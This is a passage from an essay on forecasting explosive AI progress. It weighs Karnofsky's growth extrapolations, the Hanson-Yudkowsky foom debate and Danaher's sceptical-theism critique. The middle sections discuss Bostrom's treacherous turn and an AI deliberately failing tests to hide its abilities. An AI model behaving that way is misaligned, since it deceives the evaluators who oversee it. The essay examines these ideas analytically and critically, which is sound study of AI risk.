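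This reply is correct but doesn't help the singularity forecaster much. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 80 centuries, it would have a 1.25 percent chance of ending in this one, and it might end in a slowdown. Karnofsky's other argument is stronger. Over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one extrapolation of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He suggests that the last two centuries may be a pause in the acceleration, which new technology will end by restoring an old feedback loop. But part of the old acceleration came from population growth, and that loop broke down in the twentieth century. Whether AI can replace it depends on the returns to research, so we can't settle the matter from the long history alone. According to a report on explosive growth that Karnofsky cites, explosion and stagnation are both plausible.

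Thorstad is right that failing to refute a possibility isn't evidence for it. But the weak hypothesis in *Rebooting the Singularity* requires less to happen than the claim he attacks, so it can start with a higher probability and needs less evidence to become likely.

### Testing a theory on nearby cases

The other way to improve the estimate is to find out whether the model is reliable. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

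Hanson thought it far too easy to invent new theories and abstractions, so he wanted their usefulness tested on cases that people know a lot about. If someone explained the huge voids between galaxies with a new kind of matter, for instance, he would ask where that matter could be found or made nearby. For distant topics, he saw little choice but to rely on ideas that had already worked on familiar ones instead of trying new ones.

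Yudkowsky asked how anyone following this advice would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas testable before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and admitted that for some observers it might not have been enough to make a decent prediction. So by his own account, someone could follow the advice carefully and still miss an event as important as the arrival of human intelligence.

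Yudkowsky's longer reply was that a nearby test may not distinguish between theories. Moore's law is consistent with chips improving simply as time passes, because of growing investment, or because of the thinking that researchers do. All three theories fit the past decades because human brains didn't get faster during them, but only the last leads to the series of ever shorter doublings once the researchers run on the chips.

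Yudkowsky gave another example from economics. Some growth models treat new ideas as combinations of old ones, so the number of possible ideas soon becomes astronomical. The models may fit the data, but the data test only the assumption that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Many other accounts of where ideas come from would fit equally well.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky had concluded that his own abstractions were just as good. The question was fair, because a theory doesn't become more credible when its rivals turn out to be poorly tested. Yudkowsky didn't believe that any mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a takeoff, and he predicted only that it would be fast.

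Both points help in deciding how far to trust a model. Hanson's rule implies that a model of research deserves little trust if it has never worked for chess programs or computer vision. If it has worked there, it deserves more trust, but only on questions where its untested rivals would give the same answer. Companies where AI already does part of the research are closer cases than Hanson and Yudkowsky had in 2008. These companies can test ideas that the two could only argue about, although the results may change again when AI does all of the research.

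### Reasons that nobody can know

Some people avoid testing by arguing that a superintelligence is so far beyond us that we can learn nothing about it from ordinary evidence. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this with an argument about God.

Atheists often point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer burning alive in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They conclude that it probably has no purpose, and that a good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so to us.

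Danaher finds the same argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom answered that good behavior in these tests wouldn't show that the AI was safe, because an AI with harmful goals might behave well until nobody could stop it. He called this a treacherous turn.

This kind of argument tends to raise doubts beyond the case it was made for. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If God may have an unknown reason for allowing the suffering, the theist can't be sure that helping is right. Philosophers disagree about whether sceptical theists can avoid this result. Bostrom says that an AI system could deliberately fail tests to hide its ability. Danaher points out that, if so, a dangerous superintelligence might already exist, perhaps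 inside a self-driving car.

Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to regard this conclusion as absurd and go back to careful testing, which has worked well so far. The other is to accept it and become even more worried than Bostrom, to the point of stopping AI research. He doesn't choose between them, and thinks people in this debate first need to agree on when a mere possibility is worth taking seriously.

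The same problem arises with evidence about growth. An enthusiast can explain a plateau in AI test scores by saying that the systems are hiding what they can do, and a critic can dismiss faster progress by saying that some unknown obstacle will soon stop it. No data could then count against either view, so neither side can cite the data as support. An obstacle that nobody can describe is no better reason to dismiss evidence for an explosion than an accelerator that nobody can describe is to dismiss evidence against one. In the formula, dismissing evidence this way amounts to giving every model almost no chance of being sound, which leaves a probability range of nearly 0 to 100 percent.

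A named mechanism is different because people can investigate it. The claim that training runs will always take at least a month is a reason to lower the probability of a finite-time singularity, and people can check how long training takes. Bostrom also names a mechanism when he claims that an AI could fail tests on purpose, and evaluators can look for signs of it. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, or describe how it would. Not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two imaginary risks cancel out.

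### Deciding with a wide range

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers like these against critics who say they are worse than none. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, there is nothing better to use, since doing nothing is also an option. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke up in 1986 also had to rely on their judgement, without large statistical trials.

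*Big Bang, Low Bar* also argues that people should take a smaller probability seriously when more is at stake. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. The reply is that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. High stakes are a reason to prepare for an explosion at a lower probability, but they are not evidence that it will happen.

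A range of 30 to 80 percent is often narrow enough for a decision. If a 30 percent chance of explosive progress is enough for a government to require AI companies to report their generation times, so is an 80 percent chance, and the government doesn't need a better estimate. But a student choosing a profession that takes ten years to learn might decide differently at 30 percent than at 80, so the student would benefit from finding out more about how the model could fail.
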